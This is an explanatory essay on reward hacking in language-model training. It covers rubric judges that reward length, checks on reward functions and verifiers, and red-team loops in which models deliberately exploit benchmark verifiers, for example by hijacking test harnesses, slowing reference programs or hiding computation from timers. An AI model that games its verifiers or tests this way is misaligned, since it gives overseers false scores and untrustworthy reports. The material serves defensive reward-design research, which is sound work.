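In the second half of their study, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged the answers both with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they didn't.

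The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The weighting of the rubrics may explain why. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria by what each one checks and found that 90.2 percent of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6 percent to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts that a good answer includes is much easier than listing every way that an answer can mislead or ramble.

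Training raised the share of criteria met in the first group from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share in the second group slipped from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Safety disclaimers gained the most, rising from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion.

A stronger judge reduced the harm but didn't remove it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6 percent of the comparisons made without a rubric.

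Mahmoud and colleagues did, however, instruct the judges in these comparisons to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Their scale for factual correctness also depends on the number of false claims, so an answer three times as long with the same proportion of errors gets a lower rating. In their analysis, answers that satisfied more of the "should contain" criteria made more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was unrelated to how many criteria an answer satisfied. The drop in factual correctness may therefore come largely from length. A reader who must act on the answer may reasonably care about the total number of errors, but the finding does not show that the policy's claims became less accurate on average.

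The evidence for the explanation based on the rubrics' balance is also correlational. Nobody trained a second policy on rubrics with more weight on avoiding errors, so the runs cannot isolate the effect of that balance. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, which removes differences in difficulty between prompts. But length, satisfied criteria and false claims all rose as training went on, so they would correlate even if none of them caused another. Mahmoud and colleagues list changing the weights, adding criteria for known faults and updating the rubrics during training as experiments that still need to be run.

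A rubric can contain mistakes as well as omissions. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, asked eleven models to write scoring rubrics for questions that could not be answered from the supplied evidence. Another model then wrote answers designed to score well on each rubric. One question asked for the probability that a drug prevents COVID-19, although the evidence included no trials of prevention. The generated rubric gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%". An answer that gave this figure scored 100, and an honest answer that no probability could be derived scored 36. The judge followed the rubric, so a more careful judge would have given the same marks.

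A dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one on 8 to 26 percent of 150 such questions, depending on which model wrote the rubric. The absolute rates are uncertain because another model decides which answers are dishonest. Qin and colleagues changed only that model's set-up, keeping 45 rubrics, their answers and their scores fixed, and the rate was 33.3, 75.6 or 66.7 percent depending on the set-up. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training.

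### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning that needs no outside judge. Their measure, the self-internalisation gap, is how differently the policy answers with and without the rubric.

They give the policy the rubric in its instructions and let it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The same policy then assigns a probability to each of those answers twice, once with the rubric and once with only the prompt. For each answer they calculate

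gap = ℓ(without rubric) − ℓ(with rubric)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. Log-probabilities are negative, and those closer to zero mean that the policy finds the text more likely. If an answer averages −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. If training brings the second figure to −0.6, the gap shrinks to −0.1, because the policy has come closer to writing such answers without help.

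Answers written with the rubric are a useful target because the panel rates them highly. With the rubric, even the untrained policy earned a panel reward of 0.75 on medical prompts, about twice the highest reward the weak-judge run reached without it. The reward with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout that run, so the gap did not shrink merely because the target got worse.

In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap narrowed at first, then levelled off or widened partway through training. The training judge's reward showed no similar warning sign and peaked at or near the end of every run. The gap was always smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward.

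Using this signal to decide when to stop training helped only a little in the medical runs with the weak judge. Across three policy sizes, the checkpoint it selected scored at most 0.13 percentage points below the best checkpoint on panel reward, while the checkpoint at the training judge's peak scored 0.45 to 1.81 points below. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much these differences would vary between runs.

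The signal also can't detect a flaw in the rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model to the trained one. The policy was moving towards the answers it would write to satisfy the rubric, including the extra length and disclaimers that the rubric rewards.

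## What can be checked before any training?

The warning signal that Mahmoud and colleagues propose needs a policy that is already in training. Designers can find many loopholes before then, because they can score any behaviour they can describe and run a verifier on any answer they can write or sample. A workable order is:

1. List each term's range, its inputs and who controls them, and work out how much accuracy each term can buy.
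2. Score scripted bad policies.
3. Rank sample behaviours by hand and compare that ranking with the reward's.
4. Run altered answers through each verifier and through a stricter one.
5. Change the form of tasks and answers without changing their content, and check that the verdicts stay the same.
6. Sample answers from the untrained model and find the tasks where a cheap verifier and a strict one disagree.

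The first three steps need little more than arithmetic.

### Ranges, inputs and trade-off rates

The table applies the first step to the search assistant, assuming the software stops the assistant after 20 searches. The last column shows how large a fall in accuracy each term can offset, using the earlier trade-off calculation.

| Term | Points per answer | What the verifier reads | Who controls it | Accuracy it can buy |
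|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0 to 1.0 | The answer and a stored reference | The assistant writes the answer, the designers the reference | – |
| Supported citation | 0 to 0.3 | The claim and the cited passage | The assistant chooses both | 30 points |
| Format | 0 to 0.2 | The answer's layout | The assistant | 20 points |
| Searches | −2.0 to 0 | The log of search calls | The assistant makes the calls, the software counts them | 10 points per search |

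The citation row shows the loophole in the worked example. The assistant chooses both the claim and the passage, and the verifier never reads the question, so the assistant can pick a claim to suit any passage it finds. A verifier that also read the question could reject claims that don't answer it.

The search row has a different problem. A perfect answer earns 1.5 points before the penalty of 0.1 per search, so after more than 15 searches it scores less than an empty answer. A designer who thinks of 0.1 as small may not notice this until they write out the range.

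*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests two more things to look for in such a list. One is a missing attribute, such as a driving reward that ignores passengers' comfort. The search assistant's list likewise has no row for admitting that it could not find an answer. The other is a redundant attribute. A driving reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice, which makes the combined weight hard to judge.

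### Scripted bad policies

A scripted policy is a fixed behaviour that a few lines of code can produce, such as refusing every question. Designers choose plainly bad scripts, score them with the reward function, and compare their totals with the total for a policy they would be happy to get.

| Scripted policy | Share correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 0.00 |
| Refuse every question, in the right format | 0% | 0.20 |
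| Search once, then copy and cite a sentence from the results | 0% | 0.40 |
| The same, with the citation repeated 20 times | 0% | 0.40 |
| Accept every penalty: search 20 times and always answer correctly | 100% | −0.50 |
| *Careful strategy, for comparison* | *40%* | *0.47* |

No script in the table scores higher than the careful strategy, but copying a sentence scores within 0.07 points of it without answering any question correctly.

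Two of the scores depend on details that the reward description doesn't specify. A refusal makes no claims, so a verifier might count all of its claims as supported. Refusing everything would then score 0.50, more than the careful strategy. If the code gives 0.3 for each supported citation instead of once per answer, the repeated citation scores 6.10. Running the scripts through the actual reward code settles both questions.

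Another useful script answers from memory without searching or citing anything. It earns 0.2 plus its accuracy, so it beats the careful strategy if the untrained model can already answer more than 27 percent of the questions correctly from memory, which designers can measure directly.

The same scripts can test every revision of the reward. Under the simple gate from earlier, every script that gets nothing right scores zero, and a script that answers from memory needs about 36 percent accuracy to win. But the script that searches 20 times and is always right still scores −0.50, less than the score for doing nothing.

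### Comparing the reward's ranking with the intended one

Designers can use scripts to test extreme behaviour. They can also write several plausible answers to one question and rank them by preference before calculating their rewards.

| Answer | Intended rank | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, supported citation, four searches | 1 | 1.1 |
| Correct, no supported citation, four searches | 2 | 0.8 |
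| Says that it could not find the answer, four searches | 3 | −0.2 |
| Wrong, supported citation, one search | 4 | 0.4 |

The reward reverses the last two. An assistant trained on it would score higher by presenting an irrelevant fact with a citation than by admitting that its search had failed. Knox and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison and point out that a single reversed pair proves that the reward is flawed. How serious the flaw is depends on how strongly people prefer the lower-scoring answer.

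Designers should rank whole batches of answers too, because the one-search shortcut shows up only in averages over many questions.

Rankings can also include choices with uncertain outcomes. Suppose the assistant can either refuse, which earns 0.2 for format, or guess without searching, which earns 0.2 plus 1.0 if the guess is right. Guessing never earns less than refusing, even when the chance of being right is tiny, so the reward gives the assistant no reason to refuse. If designers want it to answer only when it is at least 80 percent sure, they must deduct 4 points for a wrong answer, because at 80 percent the expected gain (0.8 × 1) then equals the expected loss (0.2 × 4).

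### What these checks found in driving rewards

Knox and colleagues applied eight such checks to published work on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They surveyed 19 papers and studied ten closely, usually writing to the researchers for details the papers left out. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the total reward for whole journeys.

The first check compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher total reward.

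They then calculated how often a car could crash before its expected reward fell to that of staying parked. If p is the chance of completing the trip, the break-even point is where

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

and G is the total reward for a journey. For example, suppose a reward gives 10 points per kilometre, subtracts 60 for a crash and gives nothing for staying parked. A successful 10-kilometre trip earns 100, and a crash halfway earns 50 − 60 = −10. The two sides balance when p is about 0.09. That works out at one crash every 6 kilometres, which is also the penalty divided by the points per kilometre. Requiring 100,000 kilometres between crashes would take a penalty of a million points.

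Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the estimated rate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would still have been worth driving. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training and which changes the behaviour that training favours. It therefore shows what the rewards specify but can't predict how often the trained cars crashed.

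One objection is that a realistic crash penalty would teach an unskilled car never to move. The Lego-stacking arm had the same problem. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or with a small crash penalty that rises to its true value as the car improves. The break-even check then applies to the final weights.

They also judged that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, as well as outcomes. In one of these papers, the researchers acknowledged that their cars took worse racing lines because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

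All eight research teams that explained how they designed their rewards adjusted the terms or weights by trial and error until the trained policy looked satisfactory. Knox and colleagues think this may be why they saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. But they warn that weights tuned this way may suit only one algorithm and a short training run, and that designers tend to train the final policy for longer.

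### Fuzzing a verifier

The checks so far assume that each verifier is correct. Software engineers look for errors in programs by fuzzing, or running them on many automatically altered inputs. In differential testing, they give the same inputs to two programs that should agree and inspect every disagreement. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) combines the two methods to test verifiers.

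Ray wrote a deliberately flawed verifier and a stricter one for each of three kinds of task: simple arithmetic, calls to software tools and short programs. The flaws were ones a hurried programmer might introduce. For example, the flawed maths verifier accepted any answer that contained the right number anywhere in its text. A generator altered answers in known ways, such as adding a contradictory result or changing an argument in a tool call, and labelled each altered answer right or wrong.

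| Task | Wrong answers per run | Accepted by flawed verifier | Accepted by stricter verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 120 | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Programs | 100 | 55.7% | 0% |

These rates are averages over ten runs. They show that the method works on the flaws it was built for, but they are weak evidence of how common such flaws are in real verifiers. Ray planted the flaws and wrote alterations that target them, and the stricter verifiers check for the same errors that the alterations introduce. The workloads are small, and no language model was trained.

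The same caution applies to how quickly a search found an exploit. In 94 of 100 maths trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials, a search with access only to the reward found one within two attempts. But it drew its answers from a fixed pool of templates. If 87 percent of that pool were exploits, as with the altered tool calls in the table, two random draws would include one about 98 percent of the time. So the search was probably fast because the pool contained so many exploits.

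The more useful result for designers comes from adding the stricter checks one at a time.

| Task | Share of wrong answers accepted as checks are added |
|---|---|
| Maths | Any matching number: 83%. Require a marked final answer: 23%. Reject contradictions: 23%. Require a close numerical match: 0% |
| Tool calls | Required fields present: 87%. Check the tool's name: 75%. Check argument values: 37%. Reject extra fields: 25%. Reject duplicate fields: 12%. Require nothing but the call: 0% |
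| Programs | Accept printed output: 55%. Check returned values: 26%. Add hidden tests: 0% |

For maths, requiring a marked final answer removed most of the errors. The contradiction check removed none, but it ran after the marker check, which may already have caught the same cases. Running the checks in a different order could change how many errors each one removes.

Ray also tested existing open-source verifiers. One, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten had the right value somewhere in the text but lacked the final-answer format that Ray's rules required, so whether accepting them was an error depends on what the designer asked for. A verifier built on SymPy, an algebra library, accepted none of the 60. Ray describes a trade-off between strictness and flexibility, because the SymPy verifier could parse only 76 of the 100 test answers, compared with 90 for math-verify.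 On these cases, though, both verifiers accepted all 40 correct answers.

A third verifier, jsonschema, checks whether data in JSON, a structured text format, has the required fields and types. It accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but its coverage, the share of inputs it could parse, was also zero, so it never applied its rules. The test included no correct calls and so couldn't show whether jsonschema would reject those too. A report of a false-positive rate therefore needs to include the coverage and the verdicts on some correct answers.

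For the search assistant, a designer could take citations that support their claims and alter them. Changing a number in the claim, or swapping the passage for another on the same topic, should change each verdict from accept to reject. Rewording the claim should not change the verdict. A stronger model can act as the stricter verifier, and people can review the cases where the two disagree.

### Changing the form but not the content

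Froger and colleagues tested the Gaia2 verifier by changing the correct sequence of actions for a task in ways they knew would either keep it valid or make it invalid, then checking that the verdict matched. These tests run quickly, so the team could repeat them after every change to the verifier. But the tests "only catch anticipated behaviors", and the altered sequences may not resemble anything a real agent does. A designer would be unlikely to anticipate, for example, the code-like messages that later fooled the verifier's judge during training.

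Changing a problem's form can also reveal that an answer has exploited the verifier. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles in which a model sees trains heading east or west and must find a rule that explains the direction. A good answer might be that trains with a red car go east, but a model can instead list the eastbound trains by name. A verifier that checks only whether the answer puts each train in the right group accepts both.

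Their test renames every train and car while keeping the colours and other features. The red-car rule still works, but the list now names trains that no longer exist. An answer that passes on the original puzzle but fails on the renamed one is a shortcut.

On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 83 at high. GPT-5 nano took 368, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 took none. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to training on automatically verified rewards. The comparison between released models only weakly supports this, because OpenAI's training methods are partly presumed, and two of the three Olmo models known to have had such training also took no shortcuts.

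In a more direct experiment, they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the verifier. With the weaker verifier, the scores for the original and renamed puzzles began to separate around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. When the reward used renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero. The results cover one type of puzzle.

A designer can use this idea without a trained model. A scripted answer that lists the trains by name would have revealed the loophole in the weaker verifier. However, renaming catches only shortcuts that depend on names. A rule that described each eastbound train by its complete set of features would still pass after renaming, although it would not generalise at all.

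The designers could run a similar test on the search assistant with stored search results, replacing the names in the question, the results and the reference answer with invented ones. If the assistant's answer doesn't change to match, it came from memory rather than from the passages.

Designers can run a related stress test on a language model judge by taking a set of answers and changing only features that should not matter, such as headings, length or self-praise. If the average score rises, training can exploit those features. Designers should also remove a required fact from each answer and confirm that the score falls, because a judge that ignored every change would pass the first test.

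Anyone planning to rely on an automatic detector during training can first run it on the scripted bad policies. Published accuracy figures for detectors often come from simulations. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports that six detectors together reached 78.4 percent precision (the share of flagged episodes that were hacking) and 81.7 percent recall (the share of hacking episodes that they flagged) on 2,156 episodes labelled by experts. For the other 13,091 episodes, the label depended on whether at least three of the same detectors agreed, so the paper treats those results as exploratory.

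The three application studies, on recommendations, a competitive game and robot control, were also simulated, and Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that the detectors may do worse in real systems. In a separate experiment with 600 training runs in custom environments, they reported that more complex reward functions raised the frequency of hacking by 9.4 percent, while rewards closely aligned with the true objective lowered it by 31.2 percent. This suggests that, in those environments, what the terms measure matters more than how many there are.

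### Sampling the untrained model

Alterations written by designers may miss the mistakes that a model actually makes. Sampling the untrained model can provide examples of these mistakes with little compute. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) asked an untrained model for 16 solutions to each programming task and ran them through two sets of tests. The original set, which would supply the reward, had about three tests per task, and the stricter set had about 105. A task's leakiness is the share of solutions that fail the stricter tests among those that pass the original ones.

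Zhang then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against the original tests for 400 steps, with five random seeds. Leakiness measured before training predicted where false positives would earn reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across 216 tasks (1 would mean identical order). The correlation was 0.81 and 0.70 for two other small models. On the 77 training tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9 percent of rewarded solutions failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the other 173.

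Failing the stricter tests did not always mean that a program was wrong. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the first model and confirmed that 47.6 percent were incorrect, with an uncertainty range of 36 to 61 percent. In other cases, the stricter tests rejected correct code, used invalid inputs or ran out of time. The confirmed share fell from an initial 68.8 percent as the review found more faults in the tests. Treating every disagreement as an exploit would have overestimated the problem by about a factor of two.

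A clean audit of a single task can mean very little. If only four of the 16 solutions pass the original tests and all four also pass the stricter ones, the measured leakiness is zero. But if the true rate were 60 percent, four clean results would still occur about 2.6 percent of the time (0.4⁴), so the result hardly rules out a rate that high. In each of the three model families, one task with zero measured leakiness later earned more than half of its rewards from false positives. The untrained model had passed these hard tasks between one and four times.

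The audit also predicts where false positives will occur better than it predicts how much damage they will do. A second policy, trained on the stricter tests, scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on held-out problems, and Zhang's analysis put the likely upper limit on that gain at 0.75 points.

The predictions may have been accurate because these small models mostly repeated mistakes they already made before training. Wrong outputs that earned reward during training also appeared in samples from the untrained models, and their share did not grow over the 400 steps. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training. If a policy discovers an exploit only during training, as the Gaia2 agent did, no number of samples from the untrained model would reveal it.

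## How well do people and AI models find exploits when asked to?

Designers can red-team a reward, which means deliberately searching for exploits in order to fix them, before a policy learns those exploits during training. In informal red-teaming, a colleague or a language model reads the reward and tries to score well without doing the task.

A colleague who read the search assistant's reward formula would soon notice that a wrong answer carries no penalty and that the citation verifier does not use the question. The one-search shortcut is harder to spot because the formula does not show how much accuracy the assistant loses by stopping after one search. The colleague could suspect the shortcut but would need measurements to confirm it.

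The result of such a search also depends on what the attacker thinks of, how long they try, whether they can read the verifier's code and when they decide to stop. Two 2026 studies, which share several authors, measured some of these effects using language models as attackers.

### Auditing 1,968 tasks

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for terminal agents, which are language models that work by typing commands into a computer. Each task has a verifier, typically a set of tests that gives full marks or none. They gave three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) the description of each task and told them to pass the verifier without solving the task. The models could not see the verifier's code.

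The models passed 4,848 times. A language model read those attempts and classed 3,632 of them (75 percent) as cheating. These exploits covered 323 tasks, or 16 percent of all tasks. Zhong and colleagues checked the first 49 of the 323 by hand and found no false alarms.

Many tasks had more than one loophole. One task asked for a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. The models passed by faking the installed software, the running process, or the program that reports the resolutions. Fixing any one of these loopholes would have left the other two open.

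The 16 percent figure is uncertain. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, a later paper by Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), reports the same 3,632 exploits but counts 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860, or 22 percent. For Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, the count rises from 13 to 47 of 89 tasks. The later paper gives no reason for the change. Both papers count 238 hackable tasks in SETA, the largest source, so the whole difference comes from the Terminal Bench family, where the sources overlap and the teams removed duplicates.

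Both figures probably underestimate how many tasks have a loophole. In a later experiment, Zhong and colleagues used 77 Terminal Bench tasks, 28 of which the audit had flagged. Gemini 3.1 Pro attacked each task three times and passed at least once on 43 of them. A judge classed only about 10 percent of the passing attacks as honest solutions, which is probably too few to explain the gap between 28 and 43.

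### An attacker, a repairer and an honest solver

Zhong and colleagues then built a loop in which three language-model agents take turns. The attacker tries to earn the reward without doing the task. The repairer studies each successful attack and changes the verifier to block it. The solver attempts the task honestly, and the loop keeps the repair only if the solver passes. Without the solver, the repairer could block every attack by rejecting every submission.

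After each fix, the attacker tries again, because closing one route often leaves another open. The loop ends when the attacker fails three times in a row, or after ten rounds. The attacker can read the verifier's code. Repairers working on different tasks share fixes to the test machinery those tasks have in common.

Gemini 3 Flash attacked and repaired the verifiers. The team then tested the repaired verifiers with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model that had not been used in the loop. In one test, it attacked without help. In another, it received descriptions of exploits that other people had published and tried to carry them out. The attack success rate is the share of these deliberate attempts that earn the reward without doing the task.

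The loop appeared to work completely on KernelBench, where a model must write a graphics processor program that matches a reference program's output but runs faster. The success rate fell from 62 percent to 0 for 15 published exploits, and from 76 percent to 0 for unaided attacks. For unaided attacks by Claude Opus 4.7, it fell from 61 percent to 0.

These figures come from one task, multiplying square matrices, which Zhong and colleagues treat as representative because the benchmark's 100 basic tasks share a verifier. The attacking models wrote their programs only once, and the team rescored those programs against each version of the verifier. The zeros therefore don't show whether an attacker who sees a rejection and tries something else would succeed.

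The KernelBench run also showed by accident why the loop needs a solver. To save money, the team replaced the solver with the benchmark's reference program. The repairer then blocked a standard way of loading custom code, and the loop did not detect the problem because the reference program never uses that method. The final verifier rejected every attack, but it also rejected every honest program that the two strong models had written.

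The team had the repairer relax two over-strict checks, which restored the honest pass rates to 98 percent for Gemini and 92 percent for Opus without letting any attack through. But when they relaxed the same checks in the round 5 verifier, the success rate of published exploits rose from 5 percent to 41 percent. The low attack rate in round 5 had come largely from the verifier accepting almost nothing. Attack success rates should therefore be reported alongside honest pass rates.

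### Stopping while known exploits still work

The results were weaker on Terminal Bench, where Zhong and colleagues used 77 varied command-line tasks and a language model as the solver.

| Attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks using published exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Unaided attacks | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts | 76% | 65% |

The repaired verifiers rejected 11 more of every 100 published exploits, but also 11 more of every 100 honest solutions. They rejected more honest solutions partly because the repairs narrowed the range of solutions they accept. On a task about debugging a statistical model, for example, the repairer added a check that blocked fake results but also rejected honest solutions that changed the model's objective.

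People discovered all eight published exploits. Each one hijacks a program or process that the verifier depends on, such as the software that runs the tests. The most successful worked in 87 percent of attempts before repair and 73 percent after. The attacker inside the loop did not know about these exploits and had to find exploits on its own. The loop ends when that attacker finds no more exploits or reaches the round limit, so a published exploit can still work after the loop ends.

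The KernelBench experiments show this more directly, because the team also ran the loop without some of its aids and recorded when the attacker gave up.

| Help available inside the loop | When the loop stopped | Published exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unaided attacks, Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No repairs* | – | 62% | 61% |
| Neither code nor shared fixes | Round 2 | 52% | 61% |
| Shared fixes only | Round 5 | 6% | 6% |
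| Code only | Round 8 | 2% | 0% |
| Code and shared fixes | Attacker still finding exploits after 14 rounds | 0% | 0% |

Without either aid, the loop classified the verifier as robust after two rounds. But more than half of the attempts with published exploits still worked, and Opus 4.7 succeeded exactly as often as before any repair. An attacker that succeeds on one attempt in five will fail three times in a row about half the time, so three failures are weak evidence that a loophole is gone.

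The bottom row shows the reverse problem. All the stored attacks had failed since round 8, yet the attacker inside the loop kept finding new exploits, so a reward design that blocks every known exploit can still have others.

Changing the verifier cannot close every loophole. One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to delete a file securely by overwriting it several times, but secure and ordinary deletion leave the same visible state in the container where the tests run. A term in a weighted sum has the same limit if the quality it is meant to score does not affect the verifier's input.

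### What reading the code adds

In another KernelBench task, the goal is to average blocks of a three-dimensional array faster. The reported speedup is the reference program's running time divided by the submitted program's. An attacker who could read the verifier's code noticed that slowing down the reference also raises this ratio, and reached a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Attackers with the code succeeded with this idea twice, and no attacker used it in 49 attempts without the code.

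Anyone who thought about the ratio could reach the idea without the code. Zhong and colleagues do not report how many attempts with the code produced the two successes, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The 49 failures are also compatible with a success rate of up to about 6 percent per attempt. But the example is a useful warning about any term that compares the policy with something else, such as a baseline or an earlier score, because the policy may be able to change what it is compared with.

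Zeng and colleagues asked whether a weaker model that can read the code could, given enough rounds, protect verifiers against stronger models. Their method first moves grading to a separate sandbox, a step that needs no attacker. The sandbox receives only the files the task asks for, so the agent cannot tamper with the programs that grade it. Up to 15 rounds of attack and repair then address the remaining loopholes.

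Every repair has to pass a review of whether it changes the task, a replay of known honest solutions, and a new honest attempt at the task. The new attempt can catch problems that the replay misses. On one task, all 11 recorded solutions passed after a repair, but a new one failed because it needed a file that the repair had stopped sending to the sandbox.

GPT-5.6 Luna attacked and repaired 102 Terminal Bench tasks. The table shows the results when Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, attacked them.

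| What Opus 5 knew or did | Original | After separation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, task description only | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack, given published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack, given the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation alone removed most of the published exploits because they relied on a shared environment. The earlier loop had struggled to block them one at a time, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

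When Opus 5 had the code, though, it still beat the repaired verifiers in 63 percent of attempts. The gap was larger on 53 KernelBench tasks, where GPT-5.6 Terra ran the loop. After repair, attackers succeeded at most 2 percent of the time without the code and 44 to 81 percent of the time with it, depending on the model.

A policy in training usually can't read its verifier, but it gets a score for each of many thousands of attempts, which could lead it to flaws that someone reading the code would find. Zeng and colleagues did not train any policy against the repaired verifiers, so nobody knows which of the two rates better predicts what training would find.

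More rounds of the loop lowered Opus 5's success rate, but by less each time. When it could read the code, it succeeded 96 percent of the time after separation, 77 percent after 2 rounds, 67 percent after 10 and 63 percent after 15. When the attacker in the loop could not read the code, the final rate was 91 percent. Attacks from the task description alone then succeeded 26 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent when the loop's attacker could read the code.

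A simpler approach collected up to 15 successful attacks at the start and made a single repair. It cost about $0.24 per task in model fees, compared with $1.45 for the full loop. After the repair, Opus 5 had a success rate of 83 percent when it had the code. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the full loop may do better partly because it uses more computation. They also chose tasks that Luna could both solve and hack, so the rates before repair overstate how vulnerable a typical task is.

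The attack-and-repair loop's "robust" verdict means that the attacker's latest attempts failed, but it does not guarantee that no exploits remain. In one KernelBench task, the loop made five repairs and stopped after the attacker then failed three times. Opus 5 later found a way to inflate the reported speed by moving the computation to a processor that the timer did not measure.

### From pass/fail tasks to weighted sums

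Nearly all these tasks have a single score, usually pass or fail, so a successful attack is easy to recognise. With a weighted sum, an attack may get only part of the reward, as the script that copies and cites a sentence does. Whether that counts as a success depends on how much reward honest behaviour would get.

A workable rule is that an attack succeeds if it earns a higher average reward than the behaviour the designers want but scores lower on a held-out measure such as accuracy. Under this rule, the attacker has to propose a way of answering a whole batch of questions, and needs the real search tool and a way to estimate accuracy. An attacker who sees only the formula can find flaws in a term but has to guess at the trade-offs between terms.

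A weighted sum also changes the honest solver's job. A repair to a pass/fail task is acceptable if the solver still passes, but a repair to a weighted sum must also keep good behaviours in the right order. For instance, doubling the search penalty to discourage an exploit would leave the careful strategy with a positive score but make the one-search shortcut even more attractive by comparison.

KernelBench is the closest of these benchmarks to a reward with several terms, because it scores both correctness and speed. Correctness acts as a gate, so a program that fails the correctness check earns nothing and any other program earns its speedup. Some attacks made programs appear faster than they were, while others returned approximate outputs just within the check's tolerance.

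When a program can run faster by giving up a little accuracy, it is hard to tell an exploit from a reasonable solution. Zhong and colleagues call one published exploit, which lowers the precision of the arithmetic, partly defensible. They also set the threshold for a successful attack at a speedup of 12 instead of 10, to exclude a few programs that were less precise but arguably legitimate. Such borderline trades are normal in a weighted sum, so designers have to decide how much accuracy they would give up for a given gain elsewhere.

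The pass/fail results should therefore apply best to flaws in a single term's verifier, since each term has a check that an attacker can try to fool. They are weaker evidence of how well attackers find bad trade-off rates between terms, because no attacker in these studies had to look for them.

### Loopholes in rules scored by points

A study of simulated regulations used scoring that is closer to a weighted sum. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 environments in which a model plans how to act under a set of rules and collects points for the results. In the social media environment, the model earns 1 point for 1,000 views, loses 10 for a removed post and loses 100 for a suspended account. Thirty-two environments reconstruct real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. Twenty contain loopholes that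 the researchers planted, and the last twenty put the same loopholes in invented worlds.

The main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and the scoring and wrote plans to earn as many points as possible. Its instructions never mentioned loopholes. A second model, the simulator, translated each plan into actions, worked out the consequences under fixed rules hidden from the first model, and added up the points. After each round of training, the system added a new rule banning each successful exploit.

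Liu, Mou and colleagues compared training against three search methods that leave the model unchanged. Each method could generate 60 plans per environment. The table shows the share of known loopholes each method found.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all 60 plans at once | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Prompt again after each new rule | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
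| Combine and mutate the best plans | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Train the model on its scores | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

Training found the most loopholes in real regulations, but in the invented worlds it did worse than writing 60 plans at once. The more useful result for a designer is that a model with no training on the task found roughly half of the known flaws from a few dozen plans. It might have remembered some real loopholes from its training text, but memory can't explain all of the result, because the methods also found 51 to 61 percent of the loopholes in the invented worlds.

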